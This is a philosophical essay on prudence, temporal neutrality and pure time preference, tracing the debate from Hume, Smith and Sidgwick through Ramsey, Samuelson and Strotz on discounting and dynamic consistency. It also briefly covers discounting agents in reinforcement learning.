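# Prudence, the present-aim theory and whether rationality requires concern for one's own future

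## What prudence asks of a person, and what it leaves open

Philosophers use "prudence" to mean promoting one's own good over one's whole life, with equal concern for all its parts. A prudent person will often accept something unpleasant now to avoid something worse later, and dental care is the usual example. Suppose a dentist finds a small cavity in Ruth's tooth. Filling it today would mean half an hour of discomfort. If she leaves it, she can expect an abscess in about two years and several days of severe pain. Ruth understands and believes this. She has the money and a free afternoon, but she goes home without the filling because she would rather avoid the discomfort today. Almost everyone would call that foolish. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also irrational, and those who think it is disagree about why.

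We can ask whether skipping the filling is bad for Ruth, whether she has a reason today to have it done, and whether she is irrational if she refuses. These are separate questions. The abscess will be bad for her when it comes, whatever anyone thinks about reasons, but someone could grant that and still ask why a pain two years away should give her a reason to act today, when she does not care about it. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim about someone's welfare is already a claim about what she has reason to do, or only a description of how her life is going. Ruth could also have a strong reason to get the filling and still not be irrational to go home without it. If the dentist had missed the cavity, she would have the same pain ahead of her, but nobody would call her irrational for leaving.

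### Neutrality about time

The equal concern in the definition of prudence is an instance of temporal neutrality, which requires giving no weight to when a benefit or harm occurs, except where timing changes how good, bad or likely it is. Prudence is temporal neutrality applied to one's own good, but Brink (2010) points out in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that neutrality is wider than prudence. Ruth's mother can care equally about all the parts of Ruth's life, and a utilitarian can care equally about all the parts of everyone's.

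Prudence in the philosophers' sense can require taking risks. If a risky career offers Ruth the best prospects over her life as a whole, then taking it is prudent, however much it alarms her family. In everyday use, prudence is close to caution. For Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, security was the first object of prudence, and the prudent man avoids risking his health, fortune, rank or reputation.

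Neutrality rules out pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit or harm only because it is later, and not because it is less certain or smaller. Suppose the filling would cause Ruth 2 units of discomfort and an abscess would cause 10, and that without the filling she has a 60 per cent chance of an abscess. If she is neutral, she multiplies the harm by its probability, gets 6, and has the filling because 6 is more than 2. If she has a pure time preference, she also multiplies by a fraction that stands for the delay alone. With a fraction of 0.3 for a two-year delay, the abscess counts for only 1.8, and she declines the filling.

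### Unequal treatment without unequal concern

A neutral person may still treat different parts of her life very differently, most plainly when the future is uncertain. If the chance of an abscess were 10 per cent rather than 60, the expected harm would fall to 1, and Ruth could skip the filling without any bias about time. Distant events are usually harder to predict than near ones, and there is always some chance that she will not live to have the toothache, so in practice a neutral person will often give later harms less weight. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) gives the example of a voucher for dinner at a favourite restaurant in a year's time, which is worth less than dinner tonight because the restaurant may close or one's tastes may change. Nobody disputes that it is rational to allow for this. He adds that economists and psychologists often lump such reasons for impatience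 together with pure time preference, and that it remains controversial how much of people's actual discounting is pure.

Neutrality also does not require spreading resources evenly. Suppose Ruth is about to leave on a walking holiday that a sore jaw would spoil, but she would hardly notice the soreness in November. If her tooth won't get worse before then, she does well to delay treatment. For the same reason, she may spend more of her savings on travel at forty than at eighty if she will get more out of it at forty. Brink compares a parent with two children, one of whom has a serious disability. Equal concern for the children may lead the parent to spend more on one of them. Equal concern for the parts of a life can likewise mean spending more on its prime, because the same money does more good then.

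Someone who wants her life to get better as it goes on is a harder case. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One runs from a deprived childhood through early struggles to success and a peaceful retirement; the other starts in bliss and slides into misery. He thinks most people would judge the improving life better. Velleman explains this preference by the story to which the good years belong, whereas the philosopher Michael Slote had described it as a preference for goods that come late. If a politician were offered ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else about his life, he would probably be indifferent. He would care a good deal if he were told that the later decade would complete a slow rise and the earlier one would precede a collapse. Winning an election after years of effort also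 redeems the effort in a way that winning the lottery would not, even if both leave him equally well off from day to day.

Brink holds that a preference of this kind is compatible with neutrality, provided that the order of events really does make the life as a whole better. The good years then count for more because of what they add to the life, and their date matters only as a means to that. Podgorski agrees, though he finds this case less clear-cut than that of uncertainty. He gives the example of a person who wants to have children after marrying and not before. The order matters very much to her, but nobody would call her biased about time. None of this helps Ruth, because someone who wanted her life to improve would get the unpleasant half-hour over with first.

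### What is good for a person

Neutrality is a rule about how to distribute benefits, and it doesn't specify what counts as a benefit. What is good for Ruth is different from what is morally good or beautiful. Giving money to charity, for example, may be morally good without being good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort theories of what is good for a person into three kinds.

Hedonists hold that a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp sets out an objection to this simple version of hedonism. It implies that a barely conscious oyster with a faint pleasure would have a better life than a flourishing human being if the oyster lived long enough.

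Desire-fulfilment theories hold that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, or what she would want if suitably informed. This differs from the view that she has reason to do whatever she now wants, because her good over time depends on her future desires as well as her present ones. Ruth's good therefore depends partly on the strong desire she will have in two years not to be in pain.

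Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

The choice between these theories matters a great deal for some lives, but it hardly matters in the case of the tooth. As Podgorski notes, plausible views of welfare typically agree that pains are bad for the person who has them, which is one reason so much of the literature on time is about pains and pleasures. T. M. Scanlon, who doubts that the notion of well-being has much use in a person's own decisions, wrote that giving up present comfort for future health feels like a sacrifice. Crisp replies that, in his own experience, giving blood feels like a sacrifice, whereas going to the dentist feels like weighing present pains against possible later ones. If Crisp is right about most people, they already count their present and future pains together.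 But he is describing only how the choice feels, and it may not feel that way to Ruth.

### Reasons, and two ways of being irrational

Objective reasons depend on the facts, whether or not the person knows them, while subjective reasons depend on her view of the facts. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that "subjective" covers two different things. They use two versions of Bernard Williams's example of someone who takes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic. In the first, a barman has served it, and it looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the second, the glass is in a garage and smells of petrol, but the person still believes it is gin and tonic. In both versions the facts count against drinking and the person's belief counts in favour, but her evidence favours drinking only in the bar. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that whether someone is being reasonable depends on the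 reasons her evidence gives her. So Ruth is reasonable to go home if the X-ray was clear, and unreasonable if it showed a dark patch that she has talked herself into seeing as a smudge.

Brink takes prudence to be primarily a theory about objective reasons. Ruth is trying to discover these reasons when she deliberates, even if it is fairer to praise or blame her based on what she could have known. Philosophers who want to test the theory therefore tend to discuss people who, like Ruth as first described, know all the relevant facts, so that ignorance cannot explain their choices.

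Philosophers now distinguish two ways in which she might be irrational. Structural irrationality is incoherence among a person's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she needs groceries. Substantive irrationality is a failure to respond to the reasons one has. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse race is unreasonable in this way, even if his attitudes are coherent.

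Ruth could be guilty of either, depending on her state of mind. Perhaps she intends to avoid the abscess and believes that she must have the filling this week to avoid it, but does not intend to have it this week. In that case she is incoherent, and both sides can agree on that. But perhaps she does not intend to avoid the abscess. She knows that the pain is coming, that it will be hers and that it will be bad, but she does not care today about pains that are two years away. Her attitudes are then consistent, at least for now. If she is irrational in this case, the most likely explanation is that the future pain gives her a reason and she is failing to respond to it. The two sides disagree about whether it gives her one.

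Some philosophers, including John Broome, use "irrational" only for incoherence. They could hold that the second Ruth has most reason to have the filling but deny that she is irrational to refuse it. How far this is a disagreement about words is debatable, but it means that an argument that someone has a reason to do something is not automatically an argument that she is irrational not to do it.

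### Hume and Smith

Two eighteenth-century positions still frame the dispute. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), would not call the coherent Ruth unreasonable. He holds that a passion, which for him includes desires as well as emotions, can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads the person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the fault really lies in the judgment and not in the passion. Outside those cases, it is not contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". The word "acknowledg'd" means that the person is not mistaken about which good is greater. Hume writes of lesser goods and not of nearer ones, but his remark plainly covers a person who takes a small relief today knowing that it will lead to a bad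 week later.

That does not commit Hume to admiring her. He calls the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind" and considers it a virtue. He denies only that reason produces it. Podgorski observes that someone who follows Hume in thinking that there are no reasons for preferences can still criticise a set of preferences for being inconsistent. Such a person cannot, however, object that a coherent preference lacks justification.

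Smith judges the same conduct from the standpoint of an impartial spectator. This is an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter, whose approval serves as a standard for the agent's conduct. The spectator does not feel Ruth's reluctance to sit in the chair. A pleasure she will enjoy in a year interests him as much as one she could have now, so when people sacrifice the future for the present, Smith writes, their conduct appears to him "absurd and extravagant in the highest degree". In a part of the book he added in 1790, Smith says that the spectator sees a person's present situation and her likely future one "nearly at the same distance". Prudence, on this account, combines the understanding to foresee remote consequences with the self-command to act on what one foresees, and Ruth lacks only the self-command.

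Hume and Smith largely agree on the psychology. Smith grants that a pleasure ten years away moves people so weakly, compared with one they could have today, that it could never prevail without support from their sense that they deserve others' approval if they wait and contempt if they give in. The two disagree about whether there is any standpoint from which a person's present desires can be judged deficient when she has made no mistake of fact. Smith offers one, but he also concedes that the present and the future are very far from being the same to the person herself. Ruth can therefore ask why she should adopt the outlook of somebody who will not feel the drill. Smith's account explains rather well why people admire the prudent, but it is less clear that it shows Ruth to be irrational.

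Henry Sidgwick later tried to do better by making equal concern for one's future an axiom. In 1984 Derek Parfit gave the dispute its present form by contrasting two theories. According to the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do what is best for himself over his whole life, and is irrational if he does what he believes will be worse for himself. According to the present-aim theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on the aims he has, or in some versions would or should have, when he acts.

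## Sidgwick's axiom of prudence and the question he put to the egoist, 1874 to 1907

Smith had offered Ruth the outlook of an impartial spectator, and she could ask why she should adopt it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) thought that a person who reflects carefully on her own good can see, without adopting that outlook, that its later parts matter as much as its earlier ones.

Sidgwick, who held a chair of moral philosophy at Cambridge, first published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and revised it until he died in 1900. Scholars usually cite the seventh edition, of 1907. In it he compares three "methods" that people use, usually mixed together, to decide what they ought to do. An egoist aims at his own greatest happiness, by which Sidgwick means the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. An intuitionist follows rules such as keeping promises and telling the truth, without working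 out the consequences. A utilitarian aims at the greatest happiness of everyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) places the book at the culmination of the classical utilitarian tradition, and Sidgwick considered himself a utilitarian. But he complained that one reviewer had taken his main object to be the "suppression of Egoism". He wrote that he was no more convinced that it is reasonable to aim at the general happiness than at one's own.

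### "Hereafter" and "Now"

Moralists had often summed up prudence as the maxim that one ought to aim at one's own good. Sidgwick worried that this was empty, since we may define "good" as what one ought to aim at. Adding "on the whole" helps, because a good on the whole has parts, and we can then ask how much each part should count. He answered that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He meant that if one experience comes before another, that alone does not make it reasonable to care more about the earlier one.

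Sidgwick allows that one may reasonably prefer a present good because it is more certain, and that a week in ten years' time may matter more than a week now if one will by then have greater means of happiness or a greater capacity for it. One doesn't have to be a hedonist to accept the axiom, which applies on any view that treats a person's good as a "mathematical whole" with parts that fall at different times. Anyone who agrees with Velleman that the order of events can make a life better will deny that a life's value is a simple sum, but this objection doesn't affect the example of Ruth's tooth.

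Sidgwick also had to explain what a person's good on the whole is. He considered defining it as whatever she would now want if she foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and imagined them adequately. He found this definition intelligible, but it contains no "ought". On this definition, if Ruth pictured the abscess as vividly as the drill and still wanted to go home, going home would be good for her on the whole. He preferred to follow Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, in thinking that the calm desire for one's own good has authority over desires that conflict with it. A person's good is then what she would want if her desires were in harmony with reason and she had only her own existence to consider. The axiom states part of what "harmony with reason" means.

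### Bentham's fourth quality

Bentham listed four qualities that determine the value of a single pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty and proximity. In a footnote, Sidgwick accepted the first three. We can trade intensity against duration, so that a mild toothache that lasts long enough is as bad as a brief severe one, and we can reduce the value of a doubtful pleasure in line with the odds. But proximity, he wrote, is a property that "it is reasonable to disregard except in so far as it diminishes uncertainty". Ruth may therefore allow for the chance that the abscess never comes, but not for the two-year wait. Sidgwick held that if he could forecast them equally well, his feelings a year from now should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute". He thought this equal concern was perhaps the most prominent element in the ordinary idea of pursuing pleasure rationally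 rather than on impulse.

Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, observes that Sidgwick gives no argument here, although he had a good one available. Sidgwick had rejected John Stuart Mill's view that higher quality makes some pleasures better, arguing that a hedonist must value pleasures only for their pleasantness. The same reasoning rules out valuing a pleasure more because it is nearer in time. Skelton adds that it also rules out valuing a pleasure more because it is certain, since a doubtful pleasure is no less valuable, even if it is less sensible to pursue.

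This is a better argument against Bentham than against Ruth. She can agree that the abscess will be as bad in two years as it would be today, and still care less about it now. To criticise her, Sidgwick needs a claim about how much she ought to care, and his only support for that claim is that it is self-evident.

### What makes an axiom self-evident

A self-evident proposition, for Sidgwick, is one whose truth we can see by understanding it and thinking about it, without inferring it from anything else. He compares the axiom of prudence to the mathematical axiom that if we add equals to equals, the wholes are equal. He knew that strong feelings and often-repeated opinions can pass for this kind of insight, so he set four tests:

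- The terms of the proposition must be clear and precise.
- It must still appear self-evident after careful reflection.
- It must be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident.
- Other people must not deny it. If someone does, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in her mind than in mine, I should be less confident.

Hurka points out in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that these tests make moral insight fallible. A proposition can seem self-evident after honest reflection and still be false.

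Most familiar moral rules fail the tests. Nearly everyone agrees that we ought to keep our promises, but people disagree about whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed completely and the person who received it has died. Skelton's *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* (2008) explains that the rules are generally unclear, clear but disputed, or in conflict with one another. Other maxims pass only because they are trivial. The rule that we should always act reasonably, for instance, means only that it is our duty to do what we judge to be our duty.

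Sidgwick thought that three principles were significant and self-evident. According to the axiom of justice, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it can be right for A to treat B that way only if there is some difference between them or their circumstances besides their being two different people. The axiom of prudence is about how to weigh Hereafter against Now. The axiom of benevolence starts from the claim that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Sidgwick adds that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, and concludes that each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it.

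Sidgwick argued for prudence and benevolence in the same way. A life is a whole made up of moments, and universal good is a whole made up of the good of individuals. He thought that no part of either whole counts for more merely because of which part it is. Hurka doubts that this comparison supports either axiom. Someone could argue that the pleasures in a life are only part of a larger whole that also includes its pains. They could add that it is irrational to favour one part of a whole, so we ought to aim at the greatest total of pleasures and pains together. We would reply that this is the wrong whole to consider. But Ruth can say the same about the whole of her life, and an egoist can say it about the whole of humanity. The comparison cannot help until we know which wholes matter, which was the original question.

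### The question to the egoist

Sidgwick noticed that people regularly asked utilitarians to prove their first principle but hardly ever asked egoists to prove theirs. On pages 418 and 419 he argues that philosophers, at least, have no right to this double standard.

An egoist resists benevolence by asking, "Why should I sacrifice my own happiness for the greater happiness of another?" Sidgwick replies that if the egoist may ask this, someone else may ask him why anyone should "sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future". The utilitarian wants the egoist to give something up for people he may not care about, and the egoist makes the same kind of demand on someone who does not care about her own future. Sidgwick then makes the question harder by asking why I should be concerned about my own future feelings any more than about other people's.

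The natural answer is that the future feelings will be mine. Sidgwick then brings in Hume, who held that the permanent self is a fiction. If a self is only "a system of coherent phenomena", a series of connected feelings, then to say that a future pain will be mine is to say that it belongs to the same series as my present feelings. Why, Sidgwick asks, should one part of the series be concerned with another part, any more than with any other series? On this view Ruth at the dentist's and Ruth with an abscess are two parts of one series, and the egoist has to explain why that connection should matter so much to Ruth at the dentist's. Parfit and others later built arguments about prudence on a similar view of the self.

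Sidgwick concludes only that people who hold Hume's view of the self cannot dismiss the request for a reason to be prudent as absurd, though many supposed that the view had a close affinity with egoism. He does not endorse the view or conclude that there is no reason to be prudent. He then leaves the matter, remarking that common sense does not think it worth while to supply anyone with reasons for seeking his own interest.

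An egoist who believes in a lasting self can reject the argument from Hume but must still answer Ruth's question. A self could last eighty years and care mainly about this afternoon, so its lasting does not explain why it should care equally about all times in its life. Sidgwick could tell Ruth that the axiom of prudence is self-evident and needs no further reason, but he would then have to tell the egoist the same about benevolence, which he considered equally self-evident.

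### The dualism of practical reason

In his last chapter Sidgwick gives the egoist a defence. He calls the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental". Because of it, he thinks, each person has an important kind of concern with how her own life goes that she does not have with how other people's lives go. He does not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not settle what an individual's ultimate rational aim is.

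The egoist needs to claim only that he ought to seek his own happiness, which gives a utilitarian no premise to argue from. But if he says that nature designed him to seek it, and so that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, the utilitarian can point out that anybody else's equal happiness is just as large a part of universal good.

Skelton finds this a weak argument for egoism. People who reject egoism do not usually deny that individuals are distinct, and this distinctness might at best justify giving oneself some preference, not caring only about oneself. G. E. Moore, who had been Sidgwick's student, tried to show in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that egoism contradicts itself. He argued that whatever is good is good absolutely, so everyone has reason to promote it. An egoist who calls his own happiness good therefore cannot add that he alone has reason to promote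 it. Skelton notes that the egoist can avoid the contradiction by saying that his happiness is good from his own point of view, which is all that Sidgwick allowed him. Moore later said merely that egoism is self-evidently false. Parfit argued instead that if the egoist may give special weight to himself, Ruth may equally well give special weight to the present.

Sidgwick could not give up either principle. As a young man he had followed Mill, but he found in Mill no reason to sacrifice his own happiness when the sacrifice would not benefit him. He then turned to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one can will as universal laws. This did not rule out egoism, since an egoist can consistently accept that everyone else should put their own happiness first too. Finally, he found in Butler a writer who recognised the authority of both self-love and conscience. Sidgwick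 called the resulting position the "Dualism of the Practical Reason". On this view, it is reasonable to do what is best for oneself and reasonable to do what is best for everyone, and nothing guarantees that these will be the same act.

Sidgwick looked hard for a guarantee that doing one's duty is always in one's own interest. The law, public opinion and conscience reward a good deal of virtuous behaviour, and selfish people miss many pleasures. But a man may love one or two people so much that a life saved at the cost of their happiness would be worthless to him, while his duty is to risk his life for strangers. Nor will sympathy always reward someone who works among people whose misery she can only slightly relieve. A God who rewarded duty would provide the guarantee, and so would the impersonal law of reward that Sidgwick found in Buddhism. But he had no intuition that either exists, and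 he did not think that wanting one to exist was much evidence that it did. Hurka notes that Moore and the philosopher C. D. Broad could not see how divine rewards would help, since egoists and utilitarians would then agree about which acts are right but still disagree about why.

Sidgwick thought that without a guarantee that duty and interest coincide, reason could not settle conflicts between them, and the stronger of our non-rational impulses would determine what we do. He did not think we should therefore give up morality. He left open whether we might accept the guarantee simply because our moral beliefs would otherwise be inconsistent, as we may accept some assumptions about nature because our other beliefs depend on them.

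Hurka explains in *Common Themes* (2014) that Sidgwick saw this as a conflict between two ethical theories, because he recognised only one kind of genuine "ought". For Sidgwick, to judge that it is reasonable for Ruth to have the filling is to judge that she ought to have it. Many philosophers would now describe the conflict as one between morality and rationality.

### Does the axiom pass the tests?

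The dualism creates a problem for the axiom of prudence. Sidgwick wrote that a collision between two ultimate rules is "absolute proof that at least one of the formulae needs qualification", and by his own account prudence and benevolence collide. He conceded at the end of the book that if nothing reconciles them, our apparent insight into what is reasonable would seem to be an illusion.

The test of agreement is not much easier to pass. Sidgwick cites Kant and Samuel Clarke, an early eighteenth-century theologian, in support of his axioms, and Hurka objects that two philosophers are hardly a consensus. Sidgwick has even less support for prudence, since he himself admits that Clarke recognised its reasonableness only indirectly and that Kant thought it a duty to seek one's own happiness only as part of the happiness of mankind. Butler supports it more clearly, but Hume is an obvious opponent.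 Hurka adds that full neutrality would also forbid us to care less about past pains than about future ones, a preference many people find perfectly reasonable.

The axiom can also be read in two ways. Sidgwick writes that it means only that a difference in time is no reason for unequal concern. Robert Shaver and David Phillips, two scholars of his work, interpret this literally, so a person who cared nothing about any of her pains, present or future, would not violate the axiom. Hurka thinks Sidgwick must have meant that one ought positively to seek one's own good, since otherwise the axiom would not support egoism and could not conflict with benevolence. Ruth violates the axiom on both readings, because she minds the drill today and does not mind the abscess.

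Hurka's main objection is about how strong the axiom is. He relies on W. D. Ross's 1930 distinction between what we ought to do other things equal and what we ought to do all things considered. Suppose I have promised to meet a friend and come across an accident on the way. Other things equal, I ought to keep my promise, and other things equal, I ought to help the victims. These claims are consistent, and if the victims' need is serious enough, all things considered I ought to help.

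Suppose Ruth is walking to the only appointment she can get when a stranger collapses in front of her. If she stops, she will miss the appointment and have the abscess, but if she walks on, the stranger will die. If the axiom is about what she ought to do other things equal, it gives her some reason to walk on, which the stranger's need easily outweighs. If it is about what she ought to do all things considered, it requires her to do what is best for herself over her whole life, and so to leave the stranger to die unless stopping would be better for her. The weaker claim is plausible, but hardly anyone would call the stronger one self-evident.

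Sidgwick needed both the weaker and the stronger claim, because prudence has to give way to the greater good of others when it is part of utilitarianism, but must not give way to anything when it is the basis of egoism. Hurka argues that Sidgwick shifted between the two, thinking of the weaker claim when he called the axiom self-evident and of the stronger when he drew conclusions from it. Sidgwick had rejected the rules of common sense for much the same fault. People generally agree on "Keep your promises" as a rough rule, for example, but they stop agreeing once someone adds the exceptions that would let it settle particular cases.

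The best reply, which Hurka attributes to Skelton and Shaver, is that Sidgwick needed only the weaker claims. Each axiom states one duty and leaves open whether there are others. If his long survey of common-sense morality shows that no further duties are self-evident, nothing is left to compete with the axioms, and rules about promises or truth-telling no longer threaten utilitarianism. Sidgwick says something close to this when he grants that he has shown the utilitarian principle to be one moral axiom, but not that it is the only one or the highest.

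Hurka answers that utilitarianism would then rest partly on eleven chapters of complicated argument, although Sidgwick claimed to be certain of it. He also points out that the reply removes the dualism, because two duties that hold only other things equal do not contradict each other, just as the promise and the duty to help do not. Sidgwick plainly believed that he faced a contradiction.

Hurka seems to have the stronger case about what Sidgwick meant. But the reply is a good defence of prudence, because the original case of Ruth requires only the weaker claim. Nobody else's good is at stake when she goes home without the filling, so if the abscess gives her a reason to have it done, other things equal, no duty to others outweighs that reason. The only consideration against it is that she does not want to have the filling today. Sidgwick thought of prudence mainly as restraining such desires,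 and did not treat them as reasons that could compete with it. Someone who thinks that all reasons for acting come from present desires will not find even the weaker axiom self-evident, and Sidgwick offers no further argument for it.

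## Discounting the future, and what consistency over time can prove, from 1928

Sidgwick gave no argument for his axiom of prudence beyond its self-evidence. Twentieth-century economists put pure time preference into mathematical form, and their work suggested one. Some people who discount the future make plans and then reverse them when only the date has changed, which looks like a kind of self-contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to everyone who discounts the future, because a person can do so very heavily all her life without ever reversing a plan.

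### Ramsey and Samuelson

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation would not discount later enjoyments. Discounting them, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". On this assumption, a nation should save a great deal. Using invented figures, he calculated that a family with £500 a year should save £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

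Ramsey was making an ethical judgment about a community that lasts forever, where most of the later enjoyments belong to people not yet born. Someone could agree with him and still wonder whether Ruth was irrational to neglect her own teeth by skipping her filling.

Later in the paper Ramsey allowed for discounting, but only at a constant rate. To explain why, he imagined people in 1928 who discounted steeply over the next fifty years and more gently after that. They would discount enjoyments in 2050 relative to those in 2000 at the gentle rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the steep rate. The two generations would disagree about how much to save for 2050, even though both discounted by the same rule.

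The American economist Paul Samuelson published what became the standard formula in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from money. He imagined watching someone spread a sum over a period. To infer anything from her spending, he had to assume how she compares satisfactions at different dates, so he supposed that she maximises the sum of her satisfactions at each moment, after reducing the later ones at a constant rate. He chose a constant rate for simplicity, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum at all. He also noticed that a person who discounts in this way will keep to her original plan if she reconsiders it later.

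### A preference that reverses in May

Suppose it is March, and Ruth can choose either a guaranteed 10 units of benefit in May or a guaranteed 15 in June. If she is neutral about time, she will wait for the 15.

If she discounts exponentially, as Samuelson assumed, she multiplies the value of a benefit by d^t, where t is the delay in months and d is a number between 0 and 1. With d = 0.5, each extra month halves the value. If she discounts hyperbolically, she multiplies the value by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means she is more impatient. With k = 1 per month, a benefit is worth half as much if delayed by one month, a third as much if delayed by two and a quarter as much if delayed by three, so each extra month reduces the value by a smaller proportion.

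| How Ruth discounts | In March: 10 in May | In March: 15 in June | In May: 10 now | In May: 15 in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Exponentially, d = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Hyperbolically, k = 1 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 10 | 7.5 |

The hyperbolic Ruth plans in March to wait for June. In April she is indifferent, because both options are worth 5 to her. In May she takes the 10, though she has learned nothing new and the benefits haven't changed in size. The exponential Ruth prefers the 10 in both March and May.

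Many people seem to be more like the hyperbolic Ruth. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, gives the example of someone who would rather have a $100 cheque now than a $200 cheque in three years, but would rather have $200 in nine years than $100 in six. The cheques are three years apart in both cases. If her preferences follow the same pattern six years from now, she will want to switch to the $100.

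### Strotz's result

The American economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discounters will carry out their plans if they are free to reconsider. He assumed that the person knows for certain what each plan will bring. She judges a plan by adding up the utility of each moment, multiplied by a weight that depends only on how far away the moment is. Her tastes and options do not otherwise change over time. Strotz proved that, on these assumptions, she is certain to keep to her plans only if her weights have the form k^t, where k is constant and t is how far away the moment is. This is the exponential rule, with k in place of d.

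Ruth's choice between May and June depends on the weight she gives June as a fraction of the weight she gives May. For the hyperbolic Ruth, this fraction is three-quarters in March, two-thirds in April and a half in May. The smaller benefit is two-thirds of the larger one, so she wants to wait when the fraction is above two-thirds and to take the 10 when it is below. To rule out reversals for benefits of every size, the fraction has to be the same however far away the two months are. Each month must therefore count for a fixed fraction of the month before, which is the exponential rule.

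The weight depends on the delay rather than the calendar date, which matters for whether someone keeps to a plan. Strotz might care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that preference gives him no reason to change his plans as the day approaches. But if he cares more about the champagne only because the day is getting nearer, he may well change them.

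Strotz described two things a person can do if she knows she will reverse. She can commit herself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. If she cannot commit herself, she can ignore any plan she won't carry out and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called consistent planning. Ruth would then see in March that she will take the 10 in May, so she would make no sacrifices for the sake of the 15.

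He did not think reversing a plan was irrational in itself. If yesterday's plan is no longer the best by today's standards, he wrote, it is not rational to follow it merely because it once was. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with herself over time, provided she takes this into account.

### Artificial agents that postpone for ever

Computer scientists took up Strotz's question because they often design artificial agents to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the weights depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. They prove that an agent is consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at any later age are proportional to the weights it gave the same dates at the start. In symbols, d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards, where d(k, t) is the weight that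 the agent at age k gives to a reward at date t, and α(k) doesn't depend on t. Their example of inconsistency is an agent that looks only two steps ahead. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step it plans to wait now and collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent that knows this about itself can treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them will want to abandon. The example has two such plans, which bring different rewards, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this lack of a unique answer another reason to use consistent weights.

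Later work has found the same behaviour in simulations. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a hyperbolic agent with one setting put off a larger reward for ever, while hyperbolic agents with the other settings tested did not reverse. Another agent, which became less short-sighted as it aged, took small immediate rewards at first and later switched to the delayed one, without acting inconsistently. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) raises a more basic difficulty. If an agent's preferences change over time, there is no single clear sense in which one way of behaving is better for it than another. A designer has to decide whether to judge the agent's behaviour by its preferences at the start, its preferences at each moment, or some other standard.

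### Consistent without being neutral

A person is dynamically consistent if she never reverses a plan merely because time has passed. A neutral person whose values stay the same is consistent, since she is an exponential discounter with d = 1. But a consistent person need not be neutral. The exponential Ruth in the table never changes her mind, yet she gives up 15 units for 10. With d = 0.01 a month, she would choose 1 unit in May over 99 in June, whether she made the choice in March, April or May.

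If we drop the assumption that the weights depend only on delay, consistency permits still stranger attitudes. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent is consistent if it gives full weight to everything before a fixed date and none to anything after it. For example, a woman of twenty might care equally about all her years until she turns sixty, and not at all about the years after that. If she keeps this attitude until her sixtieth birthday, she will never reverse a plan before then, but she may reach that birthday with no savings.

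A neutral person whose small chance of dying is the same each month would also discount exponentially. But in the table both benefits are certain, so only a pure time preference can explain why Ruth takes the 10.

Greene finds that economists often accept any rate of discounting as long as it is consistent, while many philosophers think that pure time preference is a mistake even when it is consistent. Greene counts the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, writing in 1946, and John Rawls among these philosophers. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls agreed with Sidgwick, made much the same exceptions, and held that a difference in time alone is "not a rational ground for having more or less regard" for something.

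Greene gives an example that favours the philosophers. In an experiment by the psychologist Walter Mischel, many children ate one marshmallow at once, although they could have had two by waiting a few minutes. If rationality requires only consistency, a child who does this may have a high discount rate and be making no mistake. Greene finds this implausible, because prudence seems to be something children need to learn.

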